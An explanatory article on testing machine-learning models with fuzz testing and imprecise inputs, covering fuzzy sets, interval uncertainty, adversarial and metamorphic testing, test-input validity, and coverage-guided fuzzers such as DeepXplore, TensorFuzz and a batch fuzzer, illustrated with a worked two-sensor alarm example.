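# Testing machine-learning models with fuzzy, uncertain and imprecise inputs

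## Fuzz testing, fuzzy values and the kinds of imprecise input

A machine-learning model is a program that is fitted to examples rather than given rules written by a programmer. Developers usually test it on clean data, where every case has one definite input and one correct answer. Inputs in daily use are often imprecise or incomplete because a lens is dirty, a sensor is accurate only to within a degree, or a patient leaves a question blank. Testing a model on such inputs means finding out which outputs they can lead to and whether any of those outputs would be a mistake that matters.

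People sometimes call this "fuzzy testing", a phrase with two meanings. It can be another name for fuzz testing, a software engineering technique. *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*, a 2021 post by Daniel Becker of Germany's Lamarr Institute, uses the phrase this way. The tester changes existing test inputs at random, runs the model on them, and keeps those that cause a wrong answer or new behaviour inside the model. For an image model, the changes might be blur, noise or distortion. Each changed input is still definite, and only the tester's choice of changes is random.

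"Fuzzy testing" can also mean testing with values that are themselves fuzzy or otherwise imprecise. For example, the tester might know only that a temperature is "about 20", or that it is between 19 and 21, and work out every output the model could give for the values this allows. This need not involve chance. Reserving "fuzz testing" for the random changes and "fuzzy" for values that hold to a degree helps keep the two meanings apart. "Imprecise input" is the wider term for any input that the tester can only place within a set of possible values, whether or not those values are weighted.

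### Where the two words come from

Fuzz testing began in the autumn of 1988, when a thunderstorm put noise on the phone line that Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was using to connect from home to the Unix system in his office. The noise added stray characters to what he typed, which was normal at the time, but he was surprised that they crashed ordinary programs. He set the problem as a student project and, as he recalled in UW-Madison's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, wanted a name that "would evoke the feeling of random, unstructured data". The students' tool fed random characters to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reported that between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending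 on the system.

The original fuzz testing experiment counted only a crash or a hang as a failure. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a Wisconsin textbook chapter, points out that a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass by this standard. The rule is crude, but a tester can apply it without knowing what the program should do, and it still finds bugs. Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reviewed a repeat of the experiment about thirty years later, in which 12% of the programs failed on Linux, 15% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The original tool wrote each input from scratch. Later tools alter a valid input instead, and testers have applied this approach to machine learning. The crash rule works less well there, because a model can give a wrong answer without crashing. The Lamarr Institute post notes that testers often have to tailor the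 test oracle, the rule for spotting a failure, to each application.

The other sense of "fuzzy" is more than twenty years older. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Lotfi Zadeh (1965), an electrical engineer at Berkeley, described classes without sharp boundaries. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but he considered starfish and bacteria doubtful cases. He saw the same ambiguity in "tall men" and in numbers "much greater than 1". He proposed giving each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For "much greater than 1", he suggested grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100, and called such figures precise but subjective. He also insisted that a grade is not a probability, because the imprecision comes from the lack of a clear criterion for membership rather than from a random event.

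Engineers later applied the idea to experts' estimates. According to Kreinovich's *Data Analytics Beyond Traditional Probabilistic Approach to Uncertainty*, data in medicine, meteorology and biology often come as words such as "small" or "about 1.5", and fuzzy techniques turn these words into something a computer can process. For any procedure that computes an output $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, including a trained neural network, one can then ask which values of $y$ the vague inputs allow, and to what degree.

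### What can be wrong with an input

A noisy input is definite but wrong. A clock that is two minutes fast shows 9:02 at nine o'clock, and nothing in that reading reveals the error. An owner who knows about a constant error can subtract it. Errors that change from one reading to the next are harder to correct, and the usual test is to add errors of a plausible size to good inputs and see how the output changes.

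A range states the uncertainty explicitly. If a kitchen scale is accurate to 5 grams and shows 200, the flour weighs between 195 and 205 grams. Kreinovich explains that often only such bounds are known, because learning how often an instrument errs, and by how much, requires comparing it many times with a far more accurate one. No better instrument was available for the Hubble telescope, and the comparison is too expensive to be worthwhile for a cheap sensor. The user then knows only the manufacturer's maximum error $\Delta$, so the true value for a reading $\tilde{x}$ lies in the interval $[\tilde{x} - \Delta, \tilde{x} + \Delta]$. The width of the interval can matter more than its centre. A spacecraft expected to pass an asteroid at 100 metres can take good photographs if the error is at most 10 metres, but it may crash if the error could be as large as 200.

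Graded values are another kind of imprecise input. The word "tall" fits a man of 1.80 metres only partly, even if we know his height to the millimetre. A fuzzy number likewise represents a quantity such as "about 1.5" by giving each candidate value a degree of possibility.

Sometimes the tester knows something about the probabilities, but not enough to write them down. Take a football match where all one knows is that a win is more probable than a draw. Probabilities of 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss agree with that, and so do 70%, 10% and 20%. de Campos and Antonucci, in *Imprecision in Machine Learning and AI*, argue for keeping the whole set of distributions that fit, since picking one would claim knowledge that nobody has. (For numerical quantities a common way to describe such a set is a p-box, a pair of curves that bound the unknown distribution.)

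A hedged statement differs from a graded value because it is vague about the probability of an event rather than the event itself. Suppose a doctor says that patients with lung cancer are "very likely" to have a positive X-ray. The X-ray is either positive or not, but the doctor has left the probability vague. De Campos and Antonucci translate "very likely" into a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, which turns the sentence into a partly known distribution. Those bounds are a choice, and another reader might have started at 0.80.

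Last, a value may be missing. The same article describes ten patients who were asked whether they smoke. Four said yes, two said no and four did not answer. If the analyst drops the blanks, the share of smokers is four in six, or 67%. Filling in the blanks in every possible way gives a range from 40% to 80%. The true share is 70%, so dropping the blanks happens to do little harm in this case. Non-smokers get an insurance discount, which gives smokers a reason to leave the question blank, and three of the four who did so were smokers. Leaving out missing values is safe only when the reason they are missing is unrelated to the values themselves.

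### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty from random variation aleatoric, after the Latin *alea* for the rolling of dice, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, after the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the Latin and Greek derivations and adds the complication that anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance.

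The line between random variation and lack of knowledge depends on how much detail the analyst's model includes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point about a die, but they exclude quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory leaves no hidden detail to find. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". In a sensor, jitter between readings would normally count as random variation, and a constant, unmeasured offset as lack of knowledge. A partly known distribution contains both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a forecaster who has no doubt that rain has a 50% chance on one day, but on another day puts it at 20% and has little trust in that figure because data are lacking. Graded values fit neither category, since no further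 measurement will settle whether 1.80 metres is tall.

The distinction matters in testing because treating lack of knowledge as random variation can make tests miss extreme values that are possible. If a value is known only to lie in a range, a tester might assume that all values in the range are equally likely and draw some at random. Kreinovich grants that this works well in many problems, but gives a simple case where it fails badly. Suppose we add $n$ quantities, each known only to lie between −1 and 1. The total can be anything from $-n$ to $n$. Now assume that all values are equally likely and that the quantities are independent, although nothing in the data supports independence. Each quantity then has a variance of 1/3, so the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/3}$. With 100 quantities, that is about 5.8, and random draws would almost never produce a total beyond 35, about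 six standard deviations out. But the total would be 100 if one fault pushed every value to the top of its range.

### The machine learning needed

For a tester, a trained model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, usually a list of numbers, into an output. Training adjusts $f$ on example pairs of inputs and correct outputs until a measure of error, the loss, is small. In a neural network, $f$ consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

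A classifier is a model whose output is a category. Typically the network computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. With only two categories, such as "alarm" and "no alarm", it can compute a single score and output "alarm" if that score reaches a decision threshold. Errors in the input may move the score a lot without changing the answer if the score stays on the same side of the threshold. When the score is close to the threshold, a tiny error can change the answer.

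The best-known way to look for such changes of answer is the adversarial test. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a model correctly labels negative; change "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" and the label becomes positive. For numerical inputs, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets out the usual definition. Given an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the tester looks for a change $\delta$ such that

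$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, for instance, no single number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. A tester who can see the model's weights commonly searches for the worst case within this limit, which is the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible.

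*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses a typical limit of 8/255 for changes to images in CIFAR, a benchmark of small colour images. Each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on its 255-step scale. Nobody can test every image within that limit, so in practice an image counts as robustly classified when a set of strong attack algorithms has failed on it, which is weaker than a proof that no harmful change exists.

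In adversarial testing, one successful attack is enough to fail the model, however rare such a change would be in ordinary use. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, instead measure how likely the model is to stay correct under a random disturbance. They tested ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on images of bowel tissue. It classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but 40.20% under random motion blur, with no adversary involved.

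### Two sensors and an alarm

A very small network is enough to compare the methods. Two sensors sit at two points of a machine where the values ought to match, and each of them reads 2, give or take 1. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the values at the two points. The network has two neurons and adds their outputs to get a score:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is 6 and $x_2$ is 4, the first term is 2 and the second is 0, so the score is 2. Swapping the values swaps the terms and leaves the score unchanged. The score is therefore the size of the disagreement, $|x_1 - x_2|$. The decision threshold is 1.5, so a disagreement of 2 raises the alarm.

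When both values are exactly 2, the nominal reading, both terms are 0, so the score is 0 and there is no alarm. But "give or take 1" means each value could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Nobody has calibrated the sensors, so we don't know whether some values in that range are more likely than others, or whether the two sensors tend to err in the same direction.

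## What a model should do when its input is imprecise

A test needs an input and a rule for judging the output, called the test oracle. Inputs are easy to generate with random changes, so the oracle is usually harder to obtain. For ordinary software, it can come from a specification. A square-root function should return a number whose square is the input, and a negative input should raise an error. Nobody can write such a specification for a program that reads handwriting. Downing and Bultan point out in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* that anyone who knew exactly where a classifier's boundaries belonged could program them directly instead of training the classifier.

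A learned model also gives no sign that an input makes no sense. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that is shown a picture of a car. The classifier still returns the name of an animal, because it accepts any image of the right size. Developers do have examples with known labels, but once a tester changes one, they can only assume that the original label still fits.

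### Oracles that compare outputs

A tester who doesn't know the correct output can still compare a model's outputs with each other. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a database query. A tester may not know how many records the query should return, but loosening its conditions should never reduce the number. Similarly, adding the same amount to both readings in the two-sensor alarm should leave the score unchanged, and a tester can check this without knowing whether the machine is faulty.

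Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same job and looks for disagreement. If three separately trained networks read a handwritten digit, and two output 5 while the third outputs 3, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, originally compared networks in this way. The method does not show which network is at fault, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, in which case the test passes. Good networks will also disagree about a smudge that could be a 3 or a 5, so disagreement on an imprecise input does not necessarily mean that a network is faulty.

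### Keep the answer, shift it, or leave it open

Many tests of learned models rely on a single metamorphic relation, that a small change to the input should not change the answer. This is right for changes that preserve meaning, such as a doubled space in a question or a slightly darker photograph.

Other changes alter the evidence slightly, so the output should also change slightly. If a flat measures 101 square metres instead of 100, a model that estimates prices should raise its estimate a little. The oracle is then a tolerance. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai in which engineers first state the largest deviation they will accept for a given strength of disturbance, such as a change in brightness. If the model slightly exceeds that limit, they can weaken the disturbance to find the strength at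 which the model stays within it.

When an imprecise input is consistent with more than one answer, the model should return a range or a set of answers, abstain, or ask for more information. The test oracle must then count a single confident answer as a failure, even if it happens to be right.

Suppose a model flags patients whose systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading, is 140 or more. One patient's notes give "about 140", which the clinic takes to mean 135 to 145. The model should flag this patient at 141 but not at 139. A test that requires the same answer across the whole range would fail the model for applying the cut-off correctly.

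Retraining the model so that a 2-point change in blood pressure never changes its answer would not help, because its answer could then not depend on blood pressure at all. Patients at 120 and 122 would have to get the same answer, as would patients at 122 and 124, and after 20 such steps a patient at 160 would get the same answer as a patient at 120.

For "about 140", a good model would report that either answer is possible or ask for a second measurement. If it outputs a risk estimate instead of a flag, the estimate should rise slightly between 139 and 141. For "about 170", with the same margin of 5 points, the flag should stay on across the whole range because every value in it is above the cut-off. The tester therefore has to consider both how imprecise the value is and how close it is to the cut-off.

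In most tasks nobody knows where the cut-off should be. Downing and Bultan's tool, MuL2, estimates it from labelled examples. It draws a region of fixed radius around each example, and the model should give that example's label anywhere inside the region. Where regions with different labels overlap, MuL2 treats the correct answer as uncertain and does not count a changed answer as a fault. If one patient is at 136 (no flag), another is at 144 (flag) and the radius is 5, the regions run from 131 to 141 and from 139 to 149, so a changed answer between 139 and 141 does not count as a fault.

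In 20-minute runs, Downing and Bultan discarded 279 of 15,573 apparent faults (1.8%) in LeNet1, a small network that reads digits, and 184 of 5,158 (3.6%) in ResNet20, which classifies CIFAR images. These low shares don't show that ambiguous inputs are rare, because MuL2 can recognise an ambiguous region only where two labelled examples lie close together.

### Testing written expectations with NOMOS and LAZ

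Someone still has to state which response is correct in each case. Christakis and colleagues built NOMOS so that users can write down these expectations and test them automatically. A NOMOS specification consists of conditions on the inputs, code that runs the model, and conditions on the outputs. A rule that takes $k$ runs of the model to check is called a $k$-safety property. For example, "A person with no income should be denied a loan" takes one run to check, and "A person who is granted a loan should still get it if their income rises" takes two.

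One NOMOS example uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from which models predict reoffending. NOMOS picks a person from the test data and makes a copy with between 1 and 10 more felonies, rejecting the copy if the total exceeds 20. It then runs the model on both and reports a bug if the copy gets a lower predicted risk. Another property is that if a network can read a blurred digit, it should also read the sharp original. A third is that adding one hotel guest's complaints to another guest's review should not make the model rate the review as more positive.

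Properties can also allow for chance. In Lunar Lander, a simple computer game, a model steers a spacecraft down to uneven ground, and random events affect the flight. NOMOS runs the model in ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one with lower ground. It pairs each game from the first start with one from the second and uses the same random events in both. The model should land safely at least as often from the easier start.

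*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports the fullest results, covering 32 properties over seven datasets with 5,000 tests per property. Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model. The hotel-review model averaged between 756 and 876 distinct failures on each of its four properties, or more than one test in seven. The digit network was 98% accurate on ordinary test images, but testing the blur property found about 16 cases in which it read the blurred image correctly and misread the sharp one.

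A model can pass a test just because the feature being tested has little or no effect on its output, as with the model that ignores blood pressure. No model violated the other six properties, but Enişer found that for four of them the feature almost never affected the output. Violations should also be checked, because the user may have written a poor rule. If the complaint added to a hotel review reads "nothing at all", the combined review is no more negative than before, so a slightly better rating would not be a mistake.

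Running a model thousands of times is slow, and it costs money when the model's owner charges for each call. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, IJCAI 2025) extends NOMOS into a tool called LAZ, which skips any run that can no longer affect the test's result. Suppose 15 of the 20 Lunar Lander games are over, with six safe landings from the harder start and two from the easier one. Only three games from the easier start remain, so its total can reach at most five. The property has already failed, so LAZ skips the last five games. The blur property often needs only one run, because if the network classifies the sharp image correctly, the property holds however it classifies the blurred one.

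LAZ also starts by trying the runs in different orders and keeps the fastest. On the same 32 properties, it found as many bugs as NOMOS and completed a median of 33% more tests per second, with a maximum of 60%. LAZ skipped 47% of the runs for the digit network but only 4% for a model that controls a walking robot, and one property ran 2% slower than before.

### When the changed input is no longer a fair test

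Changing an input may take it outside the task or change its correct answer. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A 5 that has turned into a blot is therefore invalid, while one that has turned into a 6 is valid but has a new label. A test generator that keeps the old label will report a failure in both cases, even though the model may have made no error.

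To find out how often this happens, Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They had 220 people label the results. Automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but many no longer matched their original labels. Among the house numbers that people found valid, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. DeepJanus and Sinvad tied for the lowest share. Sinvad alters images through a generative network instead of pixel by pixel. People recognised 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those had kept their label.

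The automatic checkers matched people's judgments 78% of the time. They measure whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it makes sense. They rejected many legible digits because the backgrounds, unlike those in the training images, were not completely black. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including patchworks in which people could see no real object.

More recent generators have the same problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 364 people in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. One of their generators was a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. When they let it make larger changes to handwritten digits, all 87 attempts produced apparent misclassifications. The assessors confirmed 35 of these images as digits, and only 12 of those still showed the intended digit.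 For photographs of pizza, the same method gave 63 genuine failures out of 73. A count of failures is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has looked at the images.

Testers can reduce the problem by limiting the changes. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) found in a small check that two assessors accepted 44% of the handwritten-digit tests from an unconstrained generator and 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical images. Staying closer may produce fewer unusual images, which are often the ones worth testing. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), many studies print sample images or report how many passed a manual check, and at least one measured the average distance between the original and the changed input. Distance is easy to compute but doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed, since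 a short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 while a large change in brightness leaves it a 1. Even a basic limit on pixel values matters. When Downing and Bultan sampled changes to digit images without one, every sample was impossible, with some values outside the scale from black to white.

Both large studies had two people look at each image and set aside those on which the two disagreed, which makes sense for counting clear mistakes. For house numbers, however, the pairs in Riccio and Tonella's study disagreed on between a quarter and a third of the images, and a hesitant answer would be correct for those images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "Unsure" and reports how often they do, but treats a high share of "Unsure" answers as a defect of the generator. A test of how a model handles imprecise input would keep these images and check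 that the model becomes less confident on them.

### Checking that edited text means the same

The same objection applies to text, where testers often assume that a typing error or a rewording doesn't change the meaning. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tested that assumption. Perturber is an IBM software library that applies one edit at a time from a catalogue of 68. (Brittlebench, an earlier benchmark, also runs and scores models.) Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same.

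The judge found the same meaning every time, a rate of 1.00, for formatting edits such as doubled spaces and for the families of edits that include padding the text with blank lines and swapping straight quotation marks for curly ones. The rate was 0.74 for word-level edits, which include typing errors, synonyms and writing "their" for "there". The average was 0.67 over all edits that a robustness test would use and 0.15 for edits meant to change the content.

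The last figure is the most important because it shows that the judge can spot at least large changes. A judge that called every pair the same would also give formatting a perfect score. But these edits are a fairly easy control, since several insert whole new instructions, so a good score on them is weaker evidence that the judge can spot small changes such as a lost "not". Tran also measured how much of the text each edit altered, because a judge's approval means little if the two versions are nearly identical. Paraphrases and other rewrites by a language model altered the text heavily, and the judge still accepted many of them.

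The rates are rough, since all the pairs come from six hand-picked inputs. Some low scores come from errors by the judge. Reordering a JSON schema, a formal description of permitted data, does not change which data it permits, but the judge tended to treat the reordered version as a new message. The judge also seems to have accepted a rewrite that changes the meaning, turning "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the opening, but it is hard to see how the rest could restore the original question.

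A language-model judge is useful for screening because it can check far more pairs than people could and flag the kinds of edit that need a closer look. Tran's check also exposed two bugs in perturber itself. However, the judge cannot establish that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, which the test oracle requires. For example, dropping an apostrophe rarely changes a sentence's meaning, but it does change the answer if the question is whether the sentence is punctuated correctly. Tran took three verdicts per pair at a setting that removes most of the randomness from the judge's output, so agreement among them shows consistency more than accuracy. The judge may also make errors on the same wording as the model under test. Human verdicts on a sample of the pairs would show how often the judge is wrong, but Tran's check included none.

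A verdict of "same" or "different" is also too coarse for some imprecise inputs. "Blood pressure about 140" is less precise than "blood pressure 140", so it should make a model less certain. If the judge calls the two inputs the same, the tester will require an unchanged answer. If the judge calls them different, the tester will drop the pair and won't learn whether the word "about" made the model less certain.

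## Searching for failures by random mutation

Once a tester can recognise a failure, they need to find inputs that cause one. Random mutations are enough when failures are common, but when failures are rare, it helps to keep any mutated input that made the system do something new and mutate it again. Tools that work this way, called coverage-guided fuzzers, have found thousands of bugs in ordinary programs. Researchers had to define "something new" differently for neural networks, and they still disagree about whether their definitions improve the search.

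### The fuzzing loop

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a form of the loop that suits imprecise inputs, because the search must keep each input within a given range. Suppose the operator of the two-sensor alarm wants to know whether two readings of "2, give or take 1" could set it off, and so counts an alarm as a failure.

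The fuzzer starts with a pool of seeds, which are the inputs it will mutate. At first the pool holds only the nominal reading, (2, 2). In each round the fuzzer draws a seed with probability proportional to its energy, a number that reflects how useful the seed has been. It then mutates the seed, say to (2.6, 3.4). The second value is outside the range from 1 to 3, so the fuzzer moves it to the nearest allowed value, which gives (2.6, 3). This projection step prevents the fuzzer from reporting failures on inputs that the operator has already ruled out.

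Next, the fuzzer runs the network on the mutant. The two neurons output 0 and 0.4, so the score is 0.4 and the alarm stays silent. The last step is feedback. The fuzzer checks whether the mutant caused a failure, and whether it activated a neuron that no earlier input had activated. Zhang and Sui count a neuron as active if the size of its output exceeds 0.1. The second neuron has now passed that mark for the first time, so the mutant joins the pool with energy

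$$e = \max(10q + 100v,\; 0.1),$$

where $q$ is 1 if the mutant activated a new neuron, $v$ is 1 if it caused a failure, and both are otherwise 0. This mutant gets 10. One that set off the alarm would get at least 100 and would also go on the list of failures. The fuzzer discards mutants that do neither. Because failing inputs have so much energy, the fuzzer returns to them often, which tends to produce many variations on the same failure.

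### What counts as new behaviour

A fuzzer for ordinary software treats an input as new if it runs a line of code, or takes a branch, that no earlier input did. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that this is little use for a neural network because the code consists mainly of matrix multiplications and simple functions applied to each number. Its branches mostly depend on the sizes of the matrices, so a sharp photograph and a blurred one run the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to run every line of code for each network in the study, but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons.

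*DeepXplore* therefore proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses.

In the alarm network, two tests are enough to reach 100% coverage, because the input (2.6, 3) activates one neuron and (2.3, 2) activates the other. The two inputs score only 0.4 and 0.3, well below the alarm threshold of 1.5, yet no later input counts as new. Larger networks can have the same problem. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier.

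The result also depends heavily on the threshold $t$. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) measured the coverage of the same network on the same test images and got 64.81% with $t = 0.25$ and 2.55% with $t = 0.75$.

Later measures are finer. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron gave during training into $k$ parts and counts how many parts the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. Odena and Goodfellow object that such measures still treat each neuron separately, which makes them easy to satisfy with few examples. Their own tool, TensorFuzz, stores the activations for each input it keeps, as a list $a(x)$. A new input counts as new coverage if its list is more than a distance $L$ from every stored list:

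$$\min_{a' \in A} \|a(x) - a'\|_2 > L.$$

$A$ is the collection of stored lists, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. In the alarm network with $L = 0.5$, the nominal reading gives the list (0, 0). A mutant with activations (0, 0.4) is too close, so the fuzzer drops it. It would keep (0, 0.7), then (0, 1.3), then (0, 1.9), which sets off the alarm. Each input it keeps brings the search closer to the failure, whereas neuron coverage stops helping after two tests. However, someone has to choose $L$ and which layers to record. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the final scores alone, or from the layer just before them.

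### The early fuzzers

DeepXplore used gradient ascent, according to *D-Score* (2023), a later paper on diagnosing image networks. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most increases some quantity. DeepXplore increased both neuron coverage and the disagreement among the networks it compared. TensorFuzz, a year later, instead used random noise and the nearest-neighbour rule. It could search for any condition the user wrote down, including one with no gradient to follow.

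Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) concentrated on keeping the mutants meaningful in *DeepHunter*. DeepHunter has four edits that change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four that move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). It moves pixels at most once in any chain of mutations, because repeated moves can make an image unrecognisable, but it can change pixel values repeatedly within a limit. If only a small share of the pixels differ from the reference image, they may differ by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the pixel-value range. Like other distance limits, this one would still allow the short stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

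DLFuzz, which also appeared in 2018, removed the need for several networks. As Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe it, the tool makes a change to the input that is too small to see and compares the network's answers before and after. A different answer counts as an error. The search tries to increase both the number of errors and neuron coverage.

### Fuzzing many inputs at once

Zhang and Sui object that the usual loop in the earlier tools handles one input per round, although graphics processors can run a network on many inputs in little more time than on one. They also criticise the tools for using the same step size for every input value, whatever its range.

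Their fuzzer works on a batch of specifications. Each specification consists of a seed, a lower and upper limit for every value in the seed, and a property the output must have. In their experiments, the property was that the network's answer must not change. They added one layer in front of the network to enforce the limits and another behind it to check the property. With 100 specifications for a single network, each round produces 100 mutants, runs them together and checks the property for each one.

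The fuzzer takes the step size for each value from that value's own range:

$$S_{b,d} = s\,(u_{b,d} - l_{b,d}).$$

Here $b$ is the number of the specification, $d$ is the position of the value in the input, $l$ and $u$ are the value's limits, and $s$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With $s = 0.1$, about ten steps cross the whole range. Both ranges in the alarm are 2 wide, so both steps are 0.2. Suppose the second sensor's range were instead 900 to 1,100. Its step would be 20, while the first sensor's would still be 0.2. A fixed step of 0.01, the default in Zhang and Sui's comparison, would need 20,000 steps to cross the wider range. They also tried a simpler version with one shared step, equal to $s$ times the average range. Here that step would be 10.1, far too large for the first sensor, whose range is only 2 wide.

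The fuzzer chooses the direction of each step using one of three methods, picked at random for the whole batch. It has a 50% chance of following the gradient towards a wrong answer, a standard adversarial attack. It has a 30% chance of adding random noise and a 20% chance of pushing each value up or down at random by half a step. So on average, only half the rounds use random mutation in the usual sense.

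Zhang and Sui tested six image classifiers on more than 400 specifications. They allowed 60 seconds in total for a batch, but 60 seconds per specification for the version that ran one input at a time. The table gives the number of failing inputs, with the number of inputs tested per second in brackets.

| Images | One at a time, fixed step | Batch, shared step | Batch, separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
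| Traffic signs (3 networks) | 19,229 (79.6) | 73,316 (407.3) | 75,208 (417.9) |
| CIFAR-100 (2 networks) | 14,562 (15.2) | 60,242 (516.4) | 61,527 (524.0) |
| TinyImageNet (1 network) | 16,890 (10.9) | 23,125 (395.1) | 25,274 (430.7) |

The paper's headline figures, 40 times the throughput and 4 times the failures, come from different benchmarks. Throughput rose 40-fold on TinyImageNet, where the number of failures rose by only half. Failures rose fourfold on the other two benchmarks, and on one of these, traffic signs, throughput rose about fivefold.

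Most of the gain comes from batching. The shared-step version accounts for about 97% of the extra failures on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, and 74% on TinyImageNet. Zhang and Sui report a difference of under 5% between the two batch versions, but in their table separate steps found 9% more failures on TinyImageNet. The shared step also differs from the baseline's fixed step, so the 97% and 74% figures don't measure the effect of batching alone. A further experiment comes closer to isolating that effect because it varied only the batch size, and it repeated each run five times. Every batch size of ten or more did far better than a batch of one, and shared and separate steps did not differ significantly at any given size.

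Separate steps helped most when $s$ was small. On TinyImageNet, using them revealed 38% more failures at $s = 0.05$, but 16% fewer at $s = 0.3$. The benchmarks leave little room for improvement from separate steps, since the ranges for image pixels are often about equally wide. Data that mix units, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, would be a fairer test, but Zhang and Sui didn't include any.

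The 40-fold speed-up would be smaller against the earlier tools. Zhang and Sui measured it against a baseline they wrote themselves, because DeepHunter has no official public code. Their baseline handles one input at a time, whereas Xie and colleagues describe DeepHunter as running a whole batch of mutants at once, and TensorFuzz also fed its network in batches.

The traffic-sign total is an average of more than 1,600 failing inputs per specification, and many of these inputs are probably near-copies of each other. A tester therefore learns little from the total about how many different problems a network has.

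### Whether coverage helps

All three versions of Zhang and Sui's fuzzer reached 100% neuron coverage on traffic signs, but the batch versions found about four times as many failures. Zhang and Sui acknowledge that coverage is a coarse measure and does not necessarily rise with the number of failures found, and other researchers have criticized it more strongly.

An early objection, raised in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), was that high-coverage tests found faults mainly because the search targeted adversarial inputs, rather than because of the coverage itself. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the same researchers also found no significant link between coverage and the rate of mistakes on natural inputs.

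Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested the assumption more directly by adding a term to existing attack algorithms that rewards more varied activations, so that the attacks would raise coverage as they searched. They then measured the number of errors found, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the categories. (If a digit classifier answers "8" to nearly every test, testers learn little about the other nine digits.) The survey reports that raising coverage could make these properties worse. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' summary, taking coverage into account led to fewer test inputs. *D-Score* also concludes from earlier evaluations that higher coverage went with fewer defects, less natural inputs and less evenly spread answers.

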